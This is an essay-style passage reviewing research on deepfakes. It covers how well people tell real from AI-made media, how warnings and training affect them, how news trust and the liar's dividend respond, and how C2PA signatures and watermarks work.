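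Viewers may also rank sources badly, as Harris admits. Even a sound ranking can fail if someone gets a fake into a trusted channel. In July 2020 hackers promoted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 others. The SalamPix pictures, too, reached the public through outlets that a careful viewer would have ranked highly.

More recent work has shifted from whether fakes are convincing to why they have done less damage than philosophers expected. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, finds no evidence that deepfakes have swung an election, although competent ones were already nearly indistinguishable from recordings. He suggests that politics contains so much spin and lying that fakes can hardly make it worse, and concludes that they could do more damage if politics were more truthful.

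This counts against predictions of sudden chaos, and against some of Rini's own wording. It is weaker evidence against her main argument about speakers gradually becoming less honest, which election results wouldn't reveal. One of his examples also proves little. Ron DeSantis used fabricated pictures of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government doctor whom many Republicans disliked, and later dropped out of the race, but nobody knows how he would have done without them.

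Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, drop the weak premise in the optimists' case and assume instead that fakes will cost nothing to make and that no test will ever detect them. They argue that courts can still handle fakes as they have always handled lying witnesses, by examining the circumstances and letting the other side challenge the evidence. They expect jurors to become shrewder and people in general to rely more on their own judgement.

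The comparison with lying witnesses is sound, but Diamantis and colleagues also say that whatever solves the problem in court could solve it elsewhere. Outside court, there is usually no opposing lawyer and no judge to order someone to hand over a phone. Rini doubts that people could quickly relearn habits from before recording, since nobody alive has lived without it. Crippen, in *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes*, is less worried, and sees a return to the caution about images that was already sensible before photography. The example of New York in 1869 is discouraging, because many adults there had been born before photography existed and some still paid ten dollars for a portrait with a ghost.

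Rini points out in a footnote that nineteenth-century habits of belief left members of marginalised groups especially likely to be unfairly disbelieved, and that smartphone videos of police brutality have helped Black Americans confront a public that doubted them. Professional norms and rankings of sources can't replace video for people in that position. If video loses some of its authority, a national broadcaster still has its reputation, but a teenager who films a beating from a bus stop has only the video, and viewers who sensibly distrust unknown accounts will discount it.

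## Can people learn to tell real recordings from fabricated ones?

If viewers could tell that a teenager's video of a beating was genuine just by watching it, they wouldn't need to know who posted it. Most studies of this ability show people a mixture of real and AI-made items and ask them to say which are which.

### More doubt or better judgement?

People who judge everything fake will catch every forgery but also reject everything real. Researchers therefore measure *discernment*, the difference between how often people accept real items and how often they accept fabricated ones. They distinguish it from *response bias*, a general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" regardless of the item.

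Suppose that viewers accept 80% of real clips and 50% of fabricated ones, and that after watching a warning about deepfakes they accept 65% of the real clips and 35% of the fabricated ones. The warning has made them more sceptical but no better at telling real clips from fabricated ones, because the difference between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points. A study that tested them only on fakes would make the warning look successful, since they now catch 65% of fakes instead of 50%.

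Whether they now make fewer mistakes depends on how common fakes are:

| Fakes among 100 clips | Correct answers before the warning | Correct answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 65 |
| 50 | 65 | 65 |
| 90 | 53 | 65 |

The warning would therefore do harm on a news site where nearly every picture is real, though it would do some good in a folder full of scams.

Many researchers report discernment as *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory:

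d′ = Z(share of fakes called fake) − Z(share of real items called fake)

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell real recordings from fabricated ones. In the example, d′ falls from 0.84 to 0.77, so by this measure the warned viewers are, if anything, slightly worse at telling them apart.

### Judges, lawyers and 28 items

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Participants did modestly but significantly worse than chance, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They scored at chance on images and audio, where they too readily accepted fakes, and below chance on video and text, where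 they too readily dismissed genuine items.

Someone who guesses at random will be right about half the time, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a score below chance. If half the videos in a test are real, a viewer who accepts 40% of the real ones and 50% of the fakes will be right only 45% of the time. That viewer has noticed some difference between real and fake videos but misinterprets it, and would do better by reversing every answer. Response bias can also pull a score below half if the test has unequal numbers of real and fake items. With 16 fakes and 12 real items, a person who called everything real would score 43%.

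University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes research in which AI-generated faces looked more authentic than photographs of real people, especially to older adults. The researchers linked this to lower activity in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in noticing things that may call for caution. The scans don't show which features of the faces misled people. With video, a plausible guess is that viewers also make the opposite mistake, because they have learned to expect glitches in fakes and then see them in real footage that is shaky, badly lit or heavily compressed.

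Legal training did not help people tell real recordings from fabricated ones in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Taking the test made them less confident, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. A judge who feels sure that a video is fake may therefore have no better grounds than a colleague who feels unsure.

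The task left out nearly everything that courts use to authenticate a recording, such as a witness, the original phone or an opponent with a reason to look for faults. The results are therefore evidence against relying on a judge's viewing of the clip, but much weaker evidence about how well a whole trial would detect a fake. Wang and his co-authors would keep the basic approach of draft Rule 901(c) but make technical screening, provenance checks and expert help routine.

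### Why other studies give higher scores

The latest meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), is slightly more encouraging. It combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. People did better on real faces than on fake ones. The analysis covers only still pictures of faces, not the video and text on which Wang's participants did worst.

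*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review whose preprint was titled *As good as chance*, covered 56 papers on fakes in several media. According to a table on the Ceartas company blog, people in those studies caught 62% of audio fakes, 57% of video fakes, 53% of fake images and 52% of fake text. Many of the fakes were made with software that few forgers would use now, so these figures are mainly a historical baseline.

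People's scores at spotting fake faces have not fallen steadily as the software has improved. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, participants looking at single images were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. They scored about 89% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, and between 75% and 82% on the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-5 interface, from 2025.

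The older program produced only faces, and its mistakes were small and local. The newer ones can draw almost anything on request, but many of the people they drew looked too perfect, and untrained viewers noticed. Viewers may not keep that advantage. Guo and colleagues used the pictures as the software produced them, whereas a forger can ask for a duller photograph, try twenty times and keep the best.

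In *Is this real?*, viewers told deepfake videos from real ones rather well and beat the detection programs they were compared with. Their confidence also roughly matched their accuracy, unlike that of Wang's participants. People did worse with newer generators in *Synthetic Realities* (2026), where 87 participants judged 18 real clips and 18 made with Google's Veo 3 and two other systems. They were right 60% of the time, leaned towards answering "AI", and often mistook real footage of natural scenes for fakes.

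*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a much larger test, with about 16,000 fakes from nine sources and 1,812 real videos. Three reviewers judged each video. They recognised 60.3% of the fakes and 71.9% of the real videos, so the share they accepted as real was at least 32 points higher for real videos than for fakes. They did far better than Wang's participants, but they could replay each video and look at a sheet of still frames, and they presumably had plenty of practice. They also wrongly called 22.8% of the real videos fake, which would be a serious loss if the footage showed an actual disaster.

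These percentages depend on which clips a researcher chooses, so none is a fixed measure of human ability. Choosing the best fakes and the oddest genuine clips can lower the score, and choosing the first fakes the software produces can raise it. People's bias towards answering "real" or "fake" also varies. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), participants leaned towards thinking that social media posts were human-made. The results for Stockner's faces and Wang's images suggest the same bias, while people in the recent video studies were often too suspicious.

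If this holds up, video has lost more of its default credibility than photographs have. That would be surprising given Rini's argument that photographs lost their credibility first and video was the last to keep it. But people in a laboratory know that some of the items are fake, and they may be far less suspicious when scrolling through pictures from friends.

### What a warning does

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from November 2023 much like the hypothetical one above. The researchers divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another learned how to use the same tools to make a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news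 items, four genuine and four fabricated, and said whether each event had happened.

People who had watched the Putin video were more likely than the third group to call an item false, with an odds ratio of 1.16. If half the third group rejected an item, about 54% of the warned group would. The researchers found no sign that this extra doubt fell more on fabricated items than on genuine ones. Both groups were barely better than chance at telling the two apart, with a d′ of 0.12 without the video and 0.14 with it, where zero is chance.

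The shift is small, and the video gave no advice on how to spot a fake, so it was unlikely to make viewers better at spotting one. But the video resembled the warnings that people often get from the news. Most viewers said it had scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe".

A warning about a specific video is more useful than a general one because it tells people what to doubt. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that a specific warning made participants more likely to think a deepfake was fake and less likely to find it reliable. Even so, people may not be able to ignore what they have seen. In a 2022 experiment reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 75 people watched a deepfake about a man called John Carter after being told it was fake. On average, they said he was "maybe"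 guilty, while 100 others who saw a video with no information about his guilt said it was almost impossible to say. To be well calibrated, viewers therefore have to stop using a fake as evidence as well as recognize it.

### Lessons in spotting fakes

Lessons that teach people what to look for do better than general warnings. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. The best one explained common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, and showed an example of each. People who took it caught 74% of fake images and accepted 80% of real ones, while people who had no lesson caught 61% and accepted 84%. Discernment, the share of real images accepted minus the share of fakes accepted, was about 54 points with the lesson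 and 45 without.

Geissler and colleagues' test was inconclusive about whether their lessons made people more sceptical of real pictures, though they conclude that the lessons didn't. For the best lesson, the results were compatible with anything from a gain of about one point on real images to a loss of about nine.

The other lessons were less effective. Written tips without pictures raised the share of fakes caught to 69%, while a game and an explanation of how image generators work made no reliable difference. People who practised on ten images and were told after each answer whether they were right had the highest average confidence of any group and caught 60% of the fakes, but neither figure differed reliably from that of the untrained group. Across the experiment, confidence and accuracy were only weakly related. This may matter outside the laboratory, since *Sure Enough to Share?*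 (2026), which used videos made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, links overconfidence to people's intentions to share such clips.

In 2024, 32 American intelligence analysts took a half-hour lesson from an expert. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, report that accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, mainly because the analysts stopped rejecting real photographs. This result would be unusual, but their figures don't support it. Each analyst judged one set of images before the lesson and another after it, and one group saw the sets in the opposite order. The 9 points come from a term in their statistical model that, in this design, measures how much the two sets differed in difficulty.

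The published results allow a fairer comparison, between trained and untrained analysts on the same images. On one set, untrained analysts scored about 72% and trained ones about 78%. On the other, the scores were about 68% and 73%. Averaged over both sets, the lesson raised the share of fakes that analysts caught by about 8 percentage points and the share of real photographs they accepted by about 3. That is still a decent improvement for half an hour of training, and the paper's separate calculation of d′ also shows a gain. The expert had included real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, which may have kept the analysts from treating every flaw as a sign of AI.

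Other lessons have made people trust real pictures less. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports that brief training raised overall accuracy by 3.69 points but made people worse at recognising real faces. Guo and colleagues also found that a general lesson covering all five of their generators reduced accuracy on real photographs in three of the five groups. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it lowered overall accuracy on single images from 88% to 81%.

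Lessons about a single image generator worked much better than the general lesson. Participants who studied the typical errors in GPT-5 images improved from 82% to 94%, while the general lesson left scores on the same generator almost unchanged, at about 75%. The specific lessons did not reliably lower scores on real photographs.

### Does the skill last, and does it transfer?

Two weeks after Geissler's lessons, none of the trained groups was reliably better at catching fakes than the untrained one. Guo and colleagues, however, retested 342 of their participants after five months and found no significant decline. Their lessons included practice questions with explanations, which may have helped people remember. But the participants who came back may have been more motivated than the rest. The study also had no untrained group, so some of the original gain could have come from practice with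 the test.

Remembering the training for longer helps only if the fakes stay the same. Guo and colleagues used new pictures in part of their follow-up, but these came from the generator each participant had already studied. None of these trials taught people about one generator and then tested them on a later one. The training would probably transfer poorly, because the flaws can change between generators. When Guo's team examined 100 pictures from each program, more than half of the StyleGAN2 faces with earrings had a mismatched pair, but none of the GPT-5 faces did. Someone who still checks the earrings might take a matching pair in a GPT-5 picture as a sign that the photograph was real.

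It is also hard to know which lesson to apply, because someone who receives a suspicious picture usually has no idea what made it. Guo's participants faced fakes from a single program and had studied what its fakes tend to look like. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people could classify both faces and voices at better than chance, but that skill with one did not carry over to the other.

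### What is a careful look worth?

A viewer's verdict is evidence with its own likelihood ratio. At Stockner's average accuracy, and if errors fall equally on real and fake faces, people say "real" about 1.3 times as often for a real face as for a fake one. Someone who was 80% confident that a photograph was real before examining it should then be about 84% confident if it looks real and about 76% confident if it looks fake. People who are poor at spotting fakes can therefore still be calibrated if they adjust their confidence only slightly after looking. The evidence on confidence suggests that many would find this difficult.

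Guo's best-trained participants had much stronger evidence. Their 94% accuracy gives a ratio of about 15, so the same person could go from 80% to 98% confidence. But that accuracy depends on knowing the forger's software. The news outlet in the bribery example let through one fake in twenty, which gave viewers a ratio of 20 even if they knew nothing about software.

Inspection is also better at exposing clumsy fakes, such as the Mendones video, than at showing that a recording is real. As fakes improve, a lack of noticeable flaws becomes weaker evidence that a recording is real.

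Asking where a recording came from is usually more useful than studying it closely. Checking the source doesn't go out of date with each new generator, but it isn't easy to teach. Reviewing earlier work, Kamali and colleagues describe a Facebook campaign of tips for spotting false news that improved Americans' discernment by 26.5%, but not for long. They also cite research from 2024 in which searching online to check a false story could make people more likely to believe it. Both results mostly concern written news, and searching for the earliest copy of a photograph may work better. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious items together, suggests that people may also do better as a group.

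Sometimes the best way to check a picture is to inspect what it shows. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, and 32 services ran late. A trained viewer might have spotted the fake sooner, but it would not have been safe to send a train across on that judgment alone.

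## Does awareness of fakes send people to trusted sources or make them doubt everything?

Nearly everyone will hear that convincing fakes exist, but few people will take a lesson in spotting them. After Tulin and colleagues showed Canadians a short video about AI-made news, the viewers called more items false but were no better at telling which ones were. The viewers could only judge the items they were shown. Outside an experiment, people can also read a newspaper more often or cancel their subscription, and those choices are better evidence of what they rely on.

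### A quiz for newspaper readers

In late February and early March 2025, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich daily, invited readers to take a short picture quiz. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tracked what the 17,199 participants did afterwards.

Each reader took one of two quizzes, assigned at random. One group saw three pairs of pictures and said which pictures in each pair, if any, were AI-generated. The other group saw similar pairs of real pictures and picked the countries where they were taken. Both groups spent about four minutes on news pictures, but only the first had to think about fakes.

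Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. About one in forty got all three right, and more than a third got none. Readers scored 88% on the country quiz.

Readers who had taken the AI quiz were more worried about disinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. This was about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6, because the average was already above 5. They also trusted every news source on the list slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. The newspaper scored 2.91 out of 3 in the comparison group, and the AI quiz lowered its score by about 0.02, the equivalent of one reader in fifty marking it down by a point.

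Campante and colleagues could also see visits and subscriptions for about 6,000 of these readers. Over the next three days, the AI group visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more than the comparison group. The difference then shrank, and from the sixth day on it was too small to distinguish from chance. After five months, however, the share of readers who had kept their subscriptions was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, which amounts to roughly a third fewer cancellations.

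These readers said they trusted the newspaper a little less, but they used it a little more. If trust means reliance, their use of the newspaper matters more than what they said. But the retention figure implies only roughly 90 cancellations in the AI group and 125 in the other, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 points.

### How a source can lose trust and gain readers

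Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate reports, so they prefer sources with less *variance*, whose reports scatter less widely around the truth. Generative AI would add the same variance, Δ, to every source, but a trustworthy outlet can keep some of it out, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

For example, a newspaper might start with a variance of 1 and a free social media feed with a variance of 3. AI raises the feed's variance by 2. The newspaper's editors let through only a quarter of that increase (α = 0.25), so the newspaper's variance rises by 0.5.

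| | Before AI fakes | After AI fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1 | 1.5 |
| Free feed | 3 | 5 |
| Newspaper's lead | 2 | 3.5 |

The newspaper has become less reliable, and a sensible reader should trust it less, but its lead over the feed has grown. A reader who would pay €3 a month for each point of that lead would have refused an €8 subscription before, when the lead was 2 points, and would accept it now. If the editors caught no fakes, the lead would still be 2 points, and the newspaper would not benefit from the feed becoming less reliable.

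The trust scores fit this account fairly well. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's score fell by less than 1%, while the scores of Instagram and the tabloid Bild each fell by about 6%. The evidence on prices fits less well. In an extended version of the model, trustworthy outlets can charge more as misinformation spreads, but the AI quiz did not change how much readers said they would pay. People may be better at deciding whether to cancel than at naming a price.

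The quiz also gave readers no information about how well the newspaper checks its pictures. Readers who stayed because they assumed the checks were good may have been right, but the experiment can't show that. Readers who can't see how many fakes an outlet lets through could reward a careless outlet as readily as a careful one.

Campante and colleagues found little sign of another possible explanation, that readers came back for entertainment because a hard quiz is more fun than an easy one. In the comparison group, readers who found the country quiz hard behaved much like those who found it easy. The extra visits also remained when the researchers left out visits to the newspaper's other surveys.

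### What loyal readers can and can't show

About 94% of the people who took the quiz already subscribed to the newspaper. They had chosen a trusted source before the experiment began, so the results don't show whether people without one would look for one. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, also works for the newspaper, which had an interest in the results.

The extra visits came from heavy readers, who averaged more than eleven visits a day. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, showed no measurable change. The quiz may still have affected them, because a 2.5% rise would have meant less than one extra visit a day per hundred light readers, which the experiment could not have detected.

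In February 2026, a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no remaining effect on concern or on trust in any of the outlets. Respondents gave the Süddeutsche Zeitung an average of 2.997 out of 3, so they were exceptionally loyal even by this newspaper's standards. If the worry had faded, it is unclear why the gap in cancellations kept growing between the second month and the fifth. Subscriptions come up for renewal at different times, which might explain some of the delay.

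The same team has run a larger trial with the newspaper's subscribers. The AEA RCT Registry entry *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes three groups. One received an article with a quiz that taught readers to spot deepfake videos, another received an ordinary article, and the third received no email. The team first planned for about 100,000 subscribers and then raised the number to 150,000, according to the entry's change log.

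The trial ended on 1 October 2025, but the registry entry lists no results. The results should show whether the first finding holds up with far more people and a comparison group that the newspaper left alone. They may not show whether readers got better at judging what to doubt, because the registered outcomes are browsing and subscribing.

### When readers suspect the source itself

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a news outlet itself publishes the doubtful picture, a possibility the AI quiz did not raise about the Süddeutsche Zeitung. The researchers asked 2,870 British adults to read an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some readers saw the original news agency photograph, and others saw an AI image of the same scene. Half of each group also saw a line giving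 the picture's source. Everyone then chose whether to sign up for the site's weekly newsletter.

The kind of picture made almost no difference on average. Sign-up rates ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the groups, a spread small enough to be due to chance.

Readers could not tell the real photograph from the AI image. Without a credit or label, 47% of those who saw the real photograph said it was AI, compared with 46% of those who saw the AI image. Naming the agency and photographer under the real photograph only reduced the 47% to 43%. The question offered no "unsure" option, so some of these answers must be guesses.

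Adena and colleagues then split the readers by whether they had identified the picture correctly. Among those who were wrong, readers shown the AI image were about 10 percentage points more likely to sign up than those shown the photograph, but among those who were right, readers shown the AI image were about 10 points less likely to do so. The researchers conclude that AI images attract readers who don't recognise them as AI-generated and put off those who do.

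The first half of that conclusion is misleading. Readers who were wrong about the AI image thought it was real, but readers who were wrong about the photograph thought it was AI. The comparison therefore mixes up the picture with what people believed about it. Some invented sign-up rates show how this works:

| | Saw the photograph | Saw the AI image |
|---|---|---|
| Thought it was real | 42% | 42% |
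| Thought it was AI | 32% | 32% |

In this table, the picture has no effect. Yet the AI image seems to raise sign-ups from 32% to 42% among readers who were wrong about the picture, and to lower them from 42% to 32% among readers who were right. The real data follow the same pattern. Adena and colleagues report that, among people who believed the same thing about the picture, which one they had seen made no systematic difference.

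The study's main finding is that people who thought the picture was AI-generated were less likely to sign up for the newsletter and rated the outlet as less accurate and trustworthy, even if they had seen a genuine photograph. It is less clear whether suspicion caused these responses. People who already disliked the site may have been readier to call its picture fake, and readers said whether they thought it was AI-generated only after deciding whether to sign up.

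The labels are somewhat better evidence, because readers were randomly assigned to see them. The AI label made readers more likely to think that the image was made by AI, and Adena and colleagues estimate that this belief lowered readers' ratings of the outlet. It may also have reduced sign-ups, but that estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive. The lower ratings may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the label, since at least one reader thought it meant that AI had written the whole article.

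If suspicion does put people off, honest outlets lose sign-ups because of fakes they never published. Since 43% of readers doubted a properly credited photograph, a 10-point drop in sign-ups among doubters would mean about four fewer sign-ups for every hundred readers. The study used only one article, about events far from Britain, from an outlet that participants did not already pay for. But together with the Munich experiment, it suggests that awareness of fakes helps a source mainly when readers think the fakes are somewhere else.

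### Calling a real recording fake

People embarrassed by a genuine recording can also take advantage of public suspicion by claiming the recording is fake. In a 2019 article, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend" and argued that such false claims become more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes. Warnings about fakes could therefore make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings.

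In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving one of four politicians, either from a written report or, in two of the experiments, from a video. Many then read a response the researchers had written for the politician, which falsely claimed that the story was fake.

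These claims come in two kinds. One appeals to *informational uncertainty*, the idea that nobody can be sure what is true any more. In 2017, for example, when reporters asked Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, about images of police violence in Catalonia, he said he had seen fake photographs dating back to 2012 and urged patience. The other, *oppositional rallying*, blames enemies. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of him insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes" and accused opponents of releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

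Both kinds of claim worked against written reports, winning the politician more support across party lines than silence or an apology did. They mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents helped in one of the two video experiments. Fact-checking could eliminate the gain in support.

The results for text are less alarming than they first seem. Claims of fakery worked at least as well as plain denials, which politicians could use long before fakes became easy to make. If the two work about equally well, most of the benefit comes from denying the story and little from public awareness of fakes. The false claims also did not generally reduce trust in the media, which is evidence against the fear that each one makes people a little more doubtful of everything.

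The video results are more likely to be out of date. The journal received the paper in April 2022 and accepted it in December 2023, so the experiments are at least three years old and some are more than four. Participants had seen much less convincing AI video than people have now, and they had less reason to believe a politician who claimed a video was AI-generated.

*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a liar's dividend for video. In the study, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech and were told of an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a 7-point scale than those who read the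 apology.

Grohmann and colleagues' paper is new, but the data come from early 2024. Comparing a deepfake claim with an apology also makes the liar's dividend look large. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so a politician who apologises might be rated lower than one who claims the video is a deepfake, even if nobody believes the claim. Schiff and colleagues compared false claims about videos with silence, which is a harder test. In the German experiment, participants who read the deepfake claim became more likely to think the clip was manipulated, but Grohmann and colleagues estimate that this explains only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Much of the rest may reflect the harm an apology does to a politician's ratings.

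More worryingly, even participants who had read an apology from the person in the video gave one of the two clips an average rating of 4.1, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant manipulated. It is still unclear whether falsely calling a video fake now works better than staying silent, because neither study tested this on people used to the AI video of 2025 and 2026.

Politicians have kept making such claims. In September 2025 reporters asked Donald Trump about a video of a bag flying out of an upstairs window at the White House. Trump said it was probably AI, but the excuse failed at once because a White House official had already told the press that the video showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump also said that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

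Four days after serious riots in October 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images and false stories about the unrest, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that relies on a news agency's report. He did not say which images he meant. Fabricated images may well have been circulating, and nothing shows that Macron was dismissing a genuine one. But nobody can check such a vague claim, and viewers could apply it to any footage they found inconvenient. A politician can make a claim like that to reporters without offering evidence, but most judges would want some before looking into it.

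False doubts can do serious harm without helping the person in the recording. Schiff and colleagues mention a video showing Gabon's president in good health. An allegation that the video was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup.

### Where people say they would check

In 2025 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked people in dozens of countries what they would do if they suspected that something important in online news was false. They could choose more than one answer. According to the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2025), 38% said they would go to a news source they trust, 35% to an official source such as a government website, and 33% to a search engine.

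Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* found that turning to a trusted news source was the most popular answer, but only 38% of people chose it. The share rises to 43% if it includes people who would look for traditional news outlets through a search engine or social media. These figures reflect what people say they would do. Many probably check less often than they think, and someone who never suspects a picture won't check it at all.

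Younger people were about as likely as older ones to name trusted news, but more likely to also name other places, such as social media, comments from other users and AI chatbots. They don't seem to have given up on institutions, though they may consult strangers as well.

Official sources are the obvious place to check an election date or a flood warning, but they can also publish altered images. Anyone who had turned to the White House's account to check the picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest would have found the altered version.

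Trust in news also makes a difference. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where it is relatively high, about half the respondents would check with a news source, and far fewer would in France, Italy and Spain. People in Britain most often named the BBC, which people of different political views use. Americans most often named CNN and Fox News. Two Americans who doubt the same video could each check it with a source they trust and get opposite answers, and both would count as having turned to an institution.

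Some people have no trusted source to turn to. Overall, 13% of respondents did not know what they would do. The figure was 29% among the fifth of respondents who could not place themselves on the political left or right, and people with little formal education were also less likely to name news, official sources or fact-checkers. The Munich experiment included almost nobody like this. Someone who already pays for a newspaper can respond to a warning about fakes by reading that paper more closely, but someone who trusts no outlet does not have that option.

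## Can signatures, watermarks and labels replace the judgement of the eye?

People who trust no newspaper could still check a picture if the file carried a reliable history. Since 2021 a group of technology companies and news organisations, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), has been writing a free technical standard for these histories, which it calls *Content Credentials*. The system does part of the job of the witness who swears to what a photograph shows and of the magazine editor who asks for the raw file.

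### How a camera signs a photograph

The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the example of someone taking a picture with a camera or phone that supports the standard. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The camera calculates a *hash* from the picture, a short string of characters that would come out differently if even one pixel changed.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, a thumbnail and details of the camera. The record may also give the time and place.
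3. It signs the record with a *private key*, a secret number. Nobody without that key can produce a matching signature, but anyone can check one with the corresponding *public key*.
4. It embeds the signed record in the image file.
5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature, and whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list.
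6. If everything matches, the software shows a badge that the viewer can open to read the record.

The signature usually belongs to the camera or editing program and doesn't name the photographer. C2PA leaves people's identities out of the core standard to protect privacy, although extensions let photographers and newspapers add their names.

A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was genuine. If Gardner had used a signing camera at Gettysburg, his photograph of the relocated corpse would have had a valid signature. C2PA warns in its own explainer that provenance alone cannot tell anyone whether content is "true, accurate or factual". A forger can also use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen, although some Sony cameras record depth, which should reveal that the subject was flat.

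Even the narrower guarantee, that a particular camera took the picture, can fail if the manufacturer makes a mistake. In September 2025 a photographer got Nikon's Z6 III to sign a picture it had not taken by loading an unsigned image into the camera and combining it with a new exposure in multiple-exposure mode. This was a modern form of the double exposure used to fake photographs of ghosts in the 1860s. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates.

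### A flood photograph on its way to a reader

A newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded high street, and her camera signs it. She crops and brightens it in an editing program that supports the standard. When she exports the picture, the program checks the camera's record, lists the original as an *ingredient* and signs a new record of the edits. C2PA recommends making new records only at significant moments, such as this export, because signing takes time and extra records make checking harder. The newspaper's publishing system then adds its own signature, and a reader opens the picture on a phone.

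The reader can check that the published picture has not changed since the newspaper signed it. But the file doesn't normally include the original photograph, so the reader can't repeat the check on the camera's record and has to trust that the editing program did it properly.

The record can get lost at almost any point. If the photographer crops the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the hash will no longer match. An editor can then sign the file again in a program that supports the standard, but takes responsibility for a crop that no record describes. The newspaper's website may drop the record when it makes a smaller copy for phones, and a social network may drop it when it compresses the picture. A screenshot is a new file with no record. Even if the record survives, the reader's app may not look for it.

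C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record online, where software can find it in one of two ways. The first is an invisible watermark in the picture that points to the record. The second is a *fingerprint*, a description of the picture loose enough to match near-copies as well as the exact file. Either could recover the flood photograph's record after a screenshot, provided that the newspaper stored a copy and the reader's app searches for it.

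### What watermarks and detectors can tell

AI companies also watermark their own output by adding a pattern to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but the corresponding software can find. Automated detectors instead look for statistical traces that AI generation leaves by accident, so they can examine files that were never watermarked.

| | Signature | Watermark | Automated detector |
|---|---|---|---|
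| Who must cooperate | The maker of the camera or program, and everyone who handles the file | The maker of the AI tool | Nobody |
| What a positive result shows | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | That a particular company's tool probably processed the file | That the file resembles known fakes |
| Main weakness | People and platforms strip the record | It doesn't show what the tool changed, and other tools may add no mark | It may miss fakes from new software |

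*Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026) describes how a watermark led people to dismiss a real photograph. In November 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna posted a picture of himself watching football with his father. Users of the social network X ran it through Google's and OpenAI's checking tools, which flagged it as AI. A note on the post then said that OpenAI's official tool had confirmed the image was AI-generated. Khanna replied that he had used AI only to blur framed family photographs, and posted the original with white boxes over the frames. The tools did not flag that version.

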